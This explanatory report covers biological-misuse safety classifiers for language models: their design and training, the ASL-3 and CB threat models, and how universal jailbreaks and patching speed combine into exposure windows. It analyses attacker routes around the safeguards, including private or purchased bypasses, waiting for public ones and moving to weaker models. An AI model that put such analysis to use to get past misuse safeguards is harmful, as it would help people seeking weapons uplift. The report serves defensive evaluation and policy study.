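# How well safety classifiers withstand attempts at biological misuse, and how fast their failures are patched

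## How biological safety classifiers work and whom they are meant to stop

A biological safety classifier is an automated filter that an AI developer runs beside a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to keep the model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The filter checks what users ask and what the model answers, and blocks prohibited content. It usually consists of a second, smaller language model, sometimes joined by a probe, which is a small calculation on the main model's internal activity. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both use such classifiers.

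Developers added safety classifiers because refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, had proved weak. A bypass, more often called a jailbreak, is a way of prompting that gets prohibited content past the safeguards. A universal bypass is a single strategy that works on most questions in a prohibited field. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) recalls that universal bypasses were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use" when the company first committed itself to stronger protections. The situation had changed little for models without classifiers by February 2026, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) again described many universal bypasses as public and effective against most AI models.

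Anthropic conceded in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that no classifier is perfect and that outside testers had already found a few ways through. A classifier's protection in practice depends on how long an attacker of a given skill needs to find a universal bypass (the time to bypass), how useful the resulting answers are, and how long the developer needs to deploy a fix after learning of the bypass (the time to patch). The exposure window is the whole period during which a bypass works in the live system, including any time before the developer knows about it.

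### Building and running a classifier

Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that the company later deployed. It starts with a "constitution", a document that lists in ordinary language the kinds of content the classifier should block and the kinds it should allow. In the paper's chemistry example, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, but scaling up the production of restricted chemicals is not. The list of allowed content is meant to limit false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifier blocks. For the version it deployed, Anthropic added a middle category of uses that could be legitimate but are also relevant to the weapons it is worried about.

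A language model then turns the rules into training examples. The researchers use a helpful-only model, a version without safeguards, because it will produce harmful examples as well as harmless ones. It generates questions and answers across all the categories, and another model removes any stray refusals. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and combining them with known bypass techniques. They also prompt a model to invent new attacks, an automated form of red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a safeguard to measure and improve it). Finally, they add harmless text collected from contractors. A developer who learns of a new threat can update the classifier fairly quickly by editing the constitution, generating new examples and retraining.

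In the 2025 design, one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the model's answer. The input classifier can stop a request before the model responds, including a request written to get around the output classifier. The output classifier's task is harder because users see the answer as the model produces it, so a filter that waited for the end would either delay the answer or act too late. The output classifier therefore estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful after each token (a word or fragment of a word), and the system cuts the answer off as soon as the estimate crosses a threshold.

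Training for this takes some care, because each example has only one label, y, covering the whole text (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). Sharma and colleagues minimise the following quantity:

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE( y, p(y = 1 | first k tokens) ), summed over k = 1, 2, … T

T is the length of the text, and p is the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, of the probability that the whole text is harmful. L_BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the true label. The sum applies it at every position so that the classifier learns to classify the text correctly early on. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly; it steadies the training, and λ sets its weight. The researchers also found that performance improved when they used the highest score so far as the estimate instead of the current score. This matches live use better,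 since a system cannot reverse its decision once it has cut off an answer.

Anthropic switched on classifiers of this type in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, at first only for biological weapons. The live classifiers were smaller than those that outside testers had attacked most heavily, and the company had set a lower target for false positives. Anthropic acknowledged that both choices might make the live system less robust than the earlier test results implied.

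### The 2026 design

Classifiers that check prompts and answers separately can miss answers that look harmless alone and are harmful only when read with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that testers had learned to exploit this gap. It introduced an exchange classifier to close it, which scores the answer in the context of the whole conversation while the model is still writing. Red-teamers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in it than in the older pair of classifiers, but it cost about 50 per cent more to run.

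To reduce computation, the researchers arranged the classifiers in a cascade. A small first-stage classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger second-stage classifier about three times its size. The first stage never refuses a request itself, so the developer can make it oversensitive without inconveniencing users. The first version sent about 10 per cent of traffic to the second stage and cut computation by a factor of 5.4. Part of this reduction came from an updated second-stage classifier, which cut computation threefold even without the cascade.

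The first stage still had to process everything, and it took up about 77 per cent of the remaining cost. Linear probes removed most of that expense. As a language model works through a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ( Wᵀψ_t + b )

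ψ_t stands for the activations at token t, W and b are learned values, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The main model already computes these activations, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

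A probe this simple makes poor use of its training data unless the researchers adjust the training in two ways. They average the probe's raw score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word does not set off the alarm. They also weight each position in the training text according to how strongly the probe suspects harm there:

w_t = exp( z_t / τ ) / Σ exp( z_s / τ ), summed over all positions s

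where z_t is the averaged score at position t and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the most suspicious passages. The reason lies in the labels. A harmful conversation often opens with a harmless passage that could equally well have led somewhere innocent. An unweighted penalty would push the probe to treat that opening as half suspicious, whereas the weighted version lets the probe rate it as harmless and wait for the harmful part.

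In the finished system, the probe monitors every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also examines the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, and in the researchers' tests a combination of this sort had a lower attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain a prohibited answer) than either part alone. The team then ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of that traffic and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 per cent, at 3.5 per cent of the computing overhead of the older pair of classifiers. These are a developer's measurements of its own product, and they also show that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests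 more often than the separate classifiers did.

OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first is a fast classifier that determines only whether the content relates to biology, and the second is a check that uses more compute and runs where needed. Anthropic's first stage instead targets bypass attempts directly.

The handling of blocked requests has also changed. When a biology request to Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, is blocked, the system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, and the user receives that model's answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch, then retrained the classifier in August on a rewritten constitution with more exceptions for benign uses. The company kept a safety margin, a band of requests that are very likely harmless but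 that the classifier still blocks. It also continued to block dual-use work, meaning research that could serve a medical or a harmful purpose, in areas such as virology and toxicology. The classifier's boundary is therefore partly a policy choice, and a wider boundary hinders legitimate biologists more.

### The threat model behind ASL-3

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, applies to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and to models for which the company cannot rule this out. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had this capability.

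Anthropic has in mind an attacker with something like an undergraduate science degree, working on a project that takes weeks or months. The company consulted the firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a workshop of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. From these discussions, it concluded that the work requires considerable knowledge and skill and often fails, and that AI would contribute mostly through repeated help over a long period. The attacker would need answers to dozens of questions.

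This is why the defences concentrate on universal bypasses. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the AI than with other tools, such as internet search. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice gains much uplift only if the model gives specific, detailed help with the great majority of the questions that come up, and its answers are reliable, since a novice cannot check them. A bypass that unlocks only one answer leaves the novice stuck at the next step, and one that makes the model's answers worse may well produce wrong instructions. Testers estimate this damage by counting the expected details in an answer, called a rubric score, and comparing it with the helpful-only model's score on the same question. The most concerning bypasses work across the field and leave the model's ability intact, although Anthropic treats both properties as matters of degree.

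This reasoning is weakest in assuming that a novice needs prolonged contact with the model. A novice might obtain a good plan in one sitting and carry it out over the following months without the model. Anthropic raised this possibility itself, said it had no confident view of how likely it was, and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. It argues that anyone with months to spend would gain far more from continuing advice, which is plausible but rests on expert opinion rather than on any experiment the company cites. Outsiders cannot easily check the argument because the full threat models are internal. If the assumption is wrong, a bypass that lasts one afternoon could matter a good deal, and limiting how long bypasses last would protect less than it appears to.

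The 2025 safeguards report sets out seven routes by which an attacker might get the help needed:

1. The attacker uses an effective universal bypass that anyone can find by searching the internet.
2. The attacker discovers an effective universal bypass and keeps it private.
3. The attacker obtains a private bypass from someone else, for example on a black market.
4. The attacker abuses an exemption meant for trusted users, either by passing the vetting or by stealing a trusted user's credentials.
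5. The attacker steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and runs it without safeguards.
6. Someone else steals the weights and makes an unprotected version widely available.
7. The attacker gains significant uplift without any of these, for instance through questions on apparently harmless topics.

Anthropic considered a public bypass by far the most likely route, though it expected one to be live on no more than one day in every five to ten. It judged all the other routes unlikely. Weight theft and abused exemptions avoid the classifiers entirely, so improving the classifiers would not stop them.

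Anthropic revised the list in February 2026. It now has eight entries, one of them redacted, and some of the judgements are less confident. Anthropic previously thought it unlikely that an attacker would find a private bypass on their own, but now calls this plausible. It adds that extensive red-teaming finds only a limited number of universal bypasses, most of which seem to degrade the model's answers. It now considers abuse of exemptions "unlikely, though not implausible", partly because it expects to grant more of them.

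### Who falls outside it

Anthropic said when it announced the measures in May 2025 that they do not aim to stop non-universal bypasses or the extraction of single facts that are already commonly available. The measures are therefore not aimed mainly at someone who needs only one missing piece of information.

State weapons programmes are also mostly outside the classifiers' threat model. This exclusion follows from the ASL-3 threshold, which concerns people with basic training, whereas state laboratories employ experts. The explicit list of excluded attackers is in the companion standard on protecting model weights from theft. In that standard, Anthropic excludes state programmes that target the company specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, on the grounds that the model should not add meaningfully to the harm they can already do. It also excludes sophisticated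 insiders, but state-backed hackers who use only broad, untargeted methods remain in scope.

That position had shifted somewhat by August 2026. To explain why it blocks so much biology on Fable 5, Anthropic cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. It also warned that sophisticated actors can present dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

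### Capability thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's more recent documents separate known weapons from novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the company's own assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, labels the lower level, for known weapons, CB-1. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. This is close to the original ASL-3 threshold, but without radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic narrowed its focus because access to materials limits radiological and nuclear weapons more than knowledge does.

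CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and the attackers of interest are moderately resourced teams with expert support. If a model reaches that level, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as the existing ones to a wider range of uses. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached CB-2. By September, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the company was already treating several Claude models as capable of CB-1 help, so its assessment of the newest one depended on whether the model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work.

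An expert team can recognise a wrong answer and may need help at only a few difficult points. The argument for concentrating on universal bypasses of the classifiers assumes that the attacker is a novice with dozens of questions, so it needs further support before it can be applied to expert teams.

OpenAI's equivalent of CB-1 is the "High" level for biology and chemistry. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, reproduces the definition, under which a model at this level can give meaningful help to novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's safeguards report uses a 2023 baseline. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI cannot deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated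 risks. A higher level, "Critical", also requires safeguards during development.

In June 2025 OpenAI expected the successors of its o3 model to reach the High threshold, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company's concern was "novice uplift". OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* also mentions assistance to highly skilled actors, although the High threshold does not describe them. The commentary on the framework fairly criticizes the definition of High for not specifying whether the model must enable nearly all novices or one in ten thousand. Anthropic's word "significantly" is similarly imprecise.

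### What an attacker brings

Skill with AI models, skill in biology, and time or money are separate resources, and an attacker may have one without the others. Discovering a bypass takes skill with AI models, but someone who can copy a working one from the internet hardly needs that skill. This is why Anthropic gives so much weight to public bypasses.

An attacker's skill in biology determines whether they can ask useful questions and notice bad answers. Professional red-teamers can succeed without this skill under test conditions. In Anthropic's public challenge, for example, an automated grader gave participants feedback on their answers, which a real attacker would not have. A novice who got past the classifier could still spend weeks acting on a wrong answer that the model stated confidently.

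Attackers with time can keep trying, and those with money can buy a bypass or hire someone who knows how to find one. The best available indication of a bypass's price is the bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report one that works. Anthropic's maximum payment was $26,000 in May 2025 and $45,000 by February 2026. The company recognises that the bounty stops being effective if a bypass is worth more to other buyers.

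The ASL-3 attacker has time but knows little biology, and needs skill with AI only when there is no existing bypass to copy or buy. The CB-2 attacker knows biology and has at least some money. Results from expert red-teamers therefore provide little direct evidence about either attacker. A group could also combine skills that no single member has.

### The surrounding layers

Classifiers work alongside several other measures. Models are still trained to refuse harmful requests, so a bypass has to defeat that training as well as the classifier. Offline monitoring applies slower, stronger checks to conversations afterward. It cannot stop an answer, but it can reveal a bypass in use. Anthropic described it in 2025 as an important backstop, but by February 2026 had given it lower priority because the results were not actionable enough. Developers can also ban accounts and refer cases to the authorities.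 Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Vetted access lets approved users work without some of the classifier's blocks. In February 2026, Anthropic's exemptions covered up to 10,000 people at one large life sciences company, users of a version for people with United States security clearances, and a few hundred others. Since November 2025, Anthropic has exempted individual employees of large organisations who can show a need, rather than whole organisations.

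## The theory: why the speed of patching could limit an attacker

The case for fast patching rests on the assumption that somebody will eventually get past any classifier. A developer can still claim that its classifiers keep the risk low if each bypass stops working before an attacker gains much from it. Anthropic included this idea in the policy that defined ASL-3, which required the company to find and fix any compromise of a live system promptly enough that the system as a whole did not meaningfully add to an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe.

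### The argument step by step

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A novice needs detailed help with dozens of questions, spread over weeks or months.
2. Universal bypasses that leave the model's ability largely intact are hard to find.
3. When one becomes public, the developer soon notices it.
4. The developer then fixes it within days.
5. A novice who relies on public bypasses therefore rarely has working help for long enough to finish the project.

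The claim about sustained help rests on the judgement of experts whom Anthropic consulted for its ASL-3 threat model. Anthropic's evidence that bypasses are hard to find comes mainly from red-teaming, in which many skilled people found few universal bypasses. The company also argues that few people had much reason to look for one, because in May 2025 the classifiers blocked a fairly narrow range of weapons-related requests and legitimate users who were affected could apply for an exemption. This argument is weaker for Claude Fable 5, whose much broader blocking at launch may have given many ordinary biologists a reason to want a bypass.

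Anthropic counts a bypass as public if people can readily find it by searching the internet for a word such as "jailbreak". The company can run the same search, so it is likely to detect any bypass that meets this definition. It also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets, and it learns of other bypasses through its bug bounty and its own red-teaming. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes a similar mix of internal and external testing among AI developers, including pre-release tests by government institutes in Britain and the United States.

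Reports from outsiders are a less dependable source. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, third parties often have no way to report a bypass to the developer, and most existing channels require overly broad confidentiality agreements. Anthropic has a channel, but participants in its bounty must sign such an agreement. Someone who refuses to sign may keep the bypass secret or publish it, in which case the company will probably see it.

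Anthropic says that fixing a bypass often takes 1 to 10 days if it can adjust the classifiers without major changes to the rest of the system. A bypass that exposes a fundamental weakness may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months. The company expected each fix to make later bypasses harder to find, because Sharma and colleagues had found that training against one category of attack can protect against very different ones.

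On these grounds, Anthropic estimated in May 2025 that a highly effective public bypass would generally be live on no more than 1 day in every 5 to 10. It expected risk to fall further because such bypasses would probably make the model's answers somewhat worse. If bypasses were live far more often, the company thought it would very likely notice and could then consider more burdensome measures. It published no calculation behind the estimate, so the figure is best read as informed judgement. When Anthropic repeated the estimate in February 2026, it knew of no public universal bypass since May 2025.

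The estimate covers bypasses, but a classifier can also stop working. Anthropic regards a period when its output classifiers are down and harmful answers get through as similar to a live bypass but worse, and it expected such periods to be rare. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one lapse, which affected only contractors' traffic, lasted eleven months.

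### How often a bypass would be live

A small calculation shows how the frequency of bypasses and the speed of patching combine. The inputs are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that public bypasses appear at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of r per day, and that each stays live for D days on average. The average number live at any moment is then rD, and the chance that none is live is exp(−rD). At least one is live for this share of the time:

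share = 1 − exp( −rD )

If D is 5 days, near the middle of Anthropic's range for a rapid response, a share of 10 per cent requires rD to be about 0.105, or one new bypass every 47 days. A share of 20 per cent requires rD to be about 0.223, or one every 22 days. Anthropic's estimate would thus be consistent with roughly eight to sixteen public bypasses a year if each lasted five days.

Each row of the table uses a different value of D. The second and third columns give the interval between new bypasses that would produce a fixed share, and the last two give the share that would result from a fixed interval.

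| Average time live (D) | Interval for a 10% share | Interval for a 20% share | Share with one every 47 days | Share with one every 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9.5 days | 4.5 days | 2% | 4% |
| 5 days | 47 days | 22 days | 10% | 20% |
| 10 days | 95 days | 45 days | 19% | 36% |

If bypasses keep appearing at the same rate, patching each one in one day instead of five cuts the exposed time by nearly four-fifths, while taking ten days almost doubles it. A developer that patches in a day could see a new bypass about once a week and still stay within the estimate.

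However, the same share of time with access can be divided quite differently. Ten per cent might mean one day in every ten, or ten days in a row in every hundred. Frequent short windows are better for an attacker who needs only one evening, but an attacker who needs a long unbroken run does better with rare long ones.

The assumption that bypasses are independent is also doubtful. One new technique may produce many variants at once, and a single fix may block several of them. For a given number of bypasses, this clustering tends to reduce the share of days on which at least one works, but it can make each period of exposure longer.

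### Inside the exposure window

D in this calculation is the whole exposure window, and the developer controls only part of it. The window has five stages:

exposure window = detection + triage + retraining + evaluation + rollout

A weakness exists from the day the classifier is deployed, but it is no use to anyone until someone discovers it. Detection is the time from that discovery until the developer learns of the bypass. The other four stages make up the time to patch.

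During triage, the developer decides how serious the bypass is and how to respond. Anthropic considers whether the bypass is public, how widely it works, how much of the model's ability it preserves, what resources a fix would take and how the fix would affect legitimate users. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for bypasses in computer security. A bypass rates as severe only if it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere, or makes a harmful task substantially quicker, cheaper or less demanding of skill. A similar test in biology would have to compare the model's answer with what a novice could find elsewhere.

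Retraining produces a new classifier, evaluation checks that it blocks the bypass without blocking too many harmless requests, and rollout puts it into the live system. Anthropic reported that retraining and evaluation together take a few hours, while rollout can take days. If those proportions are typical, faster retraining would barely shorten the time a bypass stays live. For example, if a bypass goes unnoticed for four days and rollout takes another day, it stays live for about five days however fast the retraining is.

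Even a very short window says little about durability. A patch may block one form of wording and leave the underlying weakness open, so that an attacker needs only a small change to get through again. The missing quantity is the time to the next bypass, meaning the time from the rollout of a fix until someone finds another universal bypass that works on the patched system. If a bypass stays live for D days and the system then holds for G days before the next one, the exposed share is

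share = D / (D + G)

If a developer patches each bypass in one day but a new one appears a day after each patch, its system is exposed half the time. If another developer takes ten days to patch each bypass but then goes ninety days before the next one, its system is exposed only a tenth of the time. The second system is much better protected, even though its patches take ten times as long. A record of patching times therefore needs to include how long each patch held.

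Red-teaming partly measures G, but in hours of effort instead of calendar days. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifier systems by the rate at which testers discovered vulnerabilities and by the shortest time a discovery took. In more than 1,700 hours, no tester found a universal bypass that got the final system to give highly detailed answers to all the target questions.

That result is compatible with a wide range of discovery rates. If discoveries come at random and at a constant average rate, a system that yields one universal bypass per 570 hours of searching would still have a 5 per cent chance of going 1,700 hours without one. A hundred people who each searched for an hour a day would put in 570 hours in less than six days. The number of people searching matters as much as the difficulty of the search, and it can rise quickly once a model is in public use. But searchers who report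 what they find to the developer shorten the detection stage for those bypasses.

### Building response time into an evaluation

Evaluators have begun to treat safeguards as something that developers must maintain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, summarises its approach in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025). Its longer paper is *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*.

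The Institute recommends that a developer first state what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. The developer then describes its safeguards in three groups. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep attackers from using the system, and maintenance safeguards, which include patching, keep the other two effective over time. Next, the developer gathers evidence from red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks, with third parties producing or assessing some of it. It also plans regular reassessment, because new bypasses can undermine a system that was adequate at release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify its claims, and ideally shares that justification with outsiders.

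Anyone who follows these steps has to write down the premise about sustained help, where others can criticise it. But the Institute's summary gives no maximum length for the exposure window and no minimum time a patch should hold, so a developer has to derive both figures from its own threat model.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a worked example of a safety case for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. The developer's red team tries to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many requests each tester gets fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. It grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as useful as the helpful-only model's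 answer. It measures the effect of account bans separately and adds the lost time to the curve, because constant bans would keep the testers from searching for ways around the safeguards.

The developer then estimates yearly risk:

R = A · H · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

A is the expected number of attempts per year, and H is the expected damage from a successful attempt. f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the probability of success after spending time t. The developer calculates the risk, R, once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

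Red-team results enter through p(t). Let Q be the number of requests that a novice would make per day to an unprotected model, and E(n) the time needed to evade the safeguards for n requests. Then

p_safeguarded( n/Q + E(n) ) = p_unprotected( n/Q )

A novice who has to evade safeguards reaches the same chance of success, but later. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice makes three requests a day and that thirty answers give a certain chance of success. With an unprotected model, the novice reaches that chance on day 10. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days of work, the novice reaches it on day 50, and a novice who gives up before then never reaches it.

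The researchers use a simulation to account for response time. In it, many misuse attempts start at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal bypass defeats the safeguards completely. Risk then climbs quickly and levels off at a higher level. With their example settings, it crosses the acceptable threshold three months after the bypass appears. The hypothetical developer gives itself one month to correct a dangerous situation, so it has time to improve the safeguards or, in the extreme, restrict access to the model. Anthropic made a comparable commitment in 2025 to take corrective action within 30 days of learning of any change that could materially weaken its safety argument.

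None of these durations was measured. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary and describe their risk calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The three-month delay follows largely from their assumption about how long an attempt takes. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a universal bypass let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open question. Their method is still useful because it requires a developer to state how much delay it can accept, and lets critics change one assumption at a time and see how the result changes.

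They also address a problem in testing patches. In their example, the developer retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered bypasses. A red-teamer who finds a bypass could get through all the test questions before the next update, whereas a novice in the middle of a project might need only a few answers that day. The researchers therefore run the patching process every 24 hours or after a set number of successful requests, whichever comes first. If bypasses are too rare to test the patching system fairly, the developer can make several variations of one and give them to different testers. This approach would come closer to measuring durability than timing the retraining would.

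By February 2026, Anthropic was recommending a similar standard to the whole industry. For known weapons, it wants developers to make a strong case that users cannot "reliably, sustainably" get around the restrictions. For novel weapons, the case should hold even against well-resourced and well-staffed attackers. The standard for known weapons allows occasional or brief bypasses, which makes sense only if brief access is of limited use.

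### Dozens of questions in one evening

The most direct challenge to this theory is that someone with a universal bypass could collect many answers before even the fastest developer patched it. Clymer and colleagues define a universal bypass as a procedure that a machine, or a person with trivial effort, can apply to any question to get the answer an unrestricted model would give. A person can type dozens of questions in an evening.

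Their example avoids this outcome by assuming that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. At that rate, 36 questions take 12 days, and a novice gets only 15 answers in a five-day window. Without the limit, the novice would get all 36 answers in the same window and could get hundreds more. Much of the value of fast patching therefore depends on whether novices can ask their questions in advance.

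Anthropic replies that a novice would probably gain more from continuing advice than from a single session. It adds that its classifiers try to block short requests for help as well as long ones, and that most known bypasses make the answers worse, often much worse. Its 2025 public challenge offers some support for this reply, since participants who already had answers to seven of the eight questions still needed at least three hours of active effort for the last. At three hours each, thirty questions would take ninety hours, far longer than an evening.

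This is a reasonable reply for the bypasses known in 2025. It is less reassuring for a cleaner bypass, or for a model that can anticipate in one session many of the problems a novice would meet later. Practical work produces surprises that no list of questions can cover in advance, but nobody knows how many a novice could resolve with saved answers, ordinary searches and another AI model. Anthropic itself would be less confident in its safeguards if short interactions turned out to be enough.

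### Bypasses that nobody reports

An attacker who finds a bypass and tells no one may keep it for a long time, because the developer cannot start work on a patch until it learns of the problem. To continue the illustration, an attacker who found one private bypass every two years, each lasting six months, would have access about 22 per cent of the time. That is slightly more than the upper end of Anthropic's estimate for public bypasses, and the access would come in long unbroken stretches.

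Anthropic argued in 2025 that an attacker would have to find a bypass well before everyone else looking for one, including bounty hunters, red-teamers and people who post bypasses online. An attacker who bought one on the black market would need a seller who dealt only with people who kept it secret, and would run an extra risk of detection. Anthropic added in 2026 that many bypasses exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known bypass may also block others the company has never seen.

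The overlap is probably the strongest part of this answer, because it is the only way patching can shorten the life of an undetected bypass. How often it happens has to be measured. Evidence from threat intelligence is weaker. By February 2026, Anthropic's contractors had found no universal bypasses in private spaces, but the company said it could not tell whether none existed or the contractors had failed to get into the right places. Anthropic also gives offline monitoring a lower priority, which makes a private bypass even harder to notice.

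### Attackers who wait

A patient attacker can prepare and watch the internet until a bypass appears, without having to find one. In the earlier illustration, where each bypass is live for five days, the chance that at least one is live during a 90-day project is about 86 per cent if a new one appears every 47 days, and about 99 per cent if one appears every 22 days. Patching in one day instead of five lowers these chances by only about one percentage point or less, although it cuts the total time with access from about nine days to two if bypasses appear every 47 days.

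Waiting for a bypass also violates an assumption in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, which is that a bypass's release does not affect the number or timing of attempts. If several people had put off their attempts until the release, risk would rise sooner than in the simulation.

Anthropic can reply that an attacker who waits for the next bypass gets only fragments of help, receives degraded answers, and can't know when that bypass will come. It also expects bypasses to become rarer as its fixes accumulate. Both points are somewhat persuasive for a novice who depends on continuing advice. But someone who needs only one good session can wait for another bypass, so fast patching won't stop them, and only a longer time to the next bypass would help.

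### Moving to another model

Attackers can also leave a well-protected model for a weaker one. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a user who tried to reach less restricted models after Claude refused a request related to virus research. The user tried to do this through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

Anthropic argues that its own older models add little risk even without classifiers because they are less capable. For other companies' models, it separates the risk that its own systems add from the risk that would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. In February 2026 it judged both risks to be very low but not negligible. The second judgement assumes that all developers have similar practices, so it does not apply to an industry in which some protect capable models poorly.

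Suppose three developers offer equally capable models, and each model's classifier has a working bypass 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. At least one of the three classifiers can then be bypassed 27 per cent of the time. If each has a working bypass 20 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 49 per cent. If a fourth developer offers an equally capable model with no effective classifier, an attacker who can reach it always has access, however quickly the other three developers patch their classifiers.

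## Automated tests on fixed sets of questions and attacks

The case for fast patching assumes that bypasses are hard to find, and automated tests are the easiest way to gather evidence on this. A developer runs a fixed set of questions or attacks through the classifier and counts how many it blocks. The tests measure coverage, which is how much dangerous content the classifier recognises when someone asks for it openly, and robustness, which is how much it still recognises when someone disguises the request. A classifier with complete coverage may still miss requests disguised in an unfamiliar way.

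Neither score means much without a false positive rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would get 100 per cent on both. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to human testers, for example, refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chat service.

### Grading against a helpful-only model

Coverage is easy to score, because the tester only needs to record whether the classifier blocked the question or its answer. Robustness is harder, because an attack that gets past the classifier may still produce a useless answer, so testers also give the answer a rubric score. Sharma and colleagues calculate it as follows:

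1. A helpful-only model answers the plain, undisguised question five times.
2. A second language model picks out the key details in each answer and groups them by topic. An answer usually yields between 8 and 18 topics.
3. The researchers merge these lists into one rubric, which keeps the details that recur across answers.
4. They calculate α, the average number of rubric topics that a helpful-only answer covers. It is typically about two-thirds of the rubric, because even unrestricted answers differ from one another.
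5. A grading model rewrites the attacker's answer in plain English if necessary and counts the topics it covers.

With a 50 per cent overlap threshold, an answer counts as harmful if

topics covered ≥ α / 2, rounded up

An attacker's answer counts as harmful once it covers half as many rubric topics as the average answer from an unguarded (helpful-only) model. If a rubric has 12 topics and the average helpful-only answer covers 8, the threshold is 4 topics, or a third of the rubric. Lowering the threshold makes a classifier look worse, because answers that cover fewer topics then count as successful attacks.

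The method is quick and consistent, but it measures how closely an answer resembles another model's, and nobody checks whether the instructions would work. Each topic counts equally, so an answer that lacks the one crucial detail can score as well as one that lacks a trivial detail. Sharma and colleagues found that rubrics sometimes failed to separate general knowledge from usable instructions, and that rambling answers could score well because they were long. The grader can also fail. Sharma and colleagues report that in a public demonstration in February 2025 it refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent on one of the questions. A better grader would have changed the outcome for only 0.26 per cent of submissions.

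### The 2025 test on synthetic attacks

The most widely quoted result is about chemical weapons, although people often cite it as evidence about classifiers in general. Sharma and colleagues took ten chemical-weapons questions and disguised them with known bypass techniques and text transformations, often several at once. They discarded any attack that failed to get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model. They tested the remaining attacks on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and built the classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

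The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The test used an overlap threshold of 25 per cent, with a minimum of two topics, so even fairly thin answers counted as successful attacks. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

The two published accounts describe the attack set differently. The research team's online summary gives its size as 10,000 prompts. The paper reports the result for 5,681 held-out attacks, which were built with techniques kept out of the classifiers' training data. The larger number may refer to the whole collection.

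A success rate of 4.4 per cent on a set of 10,000 attacks would still mean 440 that worked. Whether that matters depends on how they are distributed. Sharma and colleagues found that no single transformation obtained answers to all ten questions. This finding is more relevant to the threat of universal bypasses than the average success rate is.

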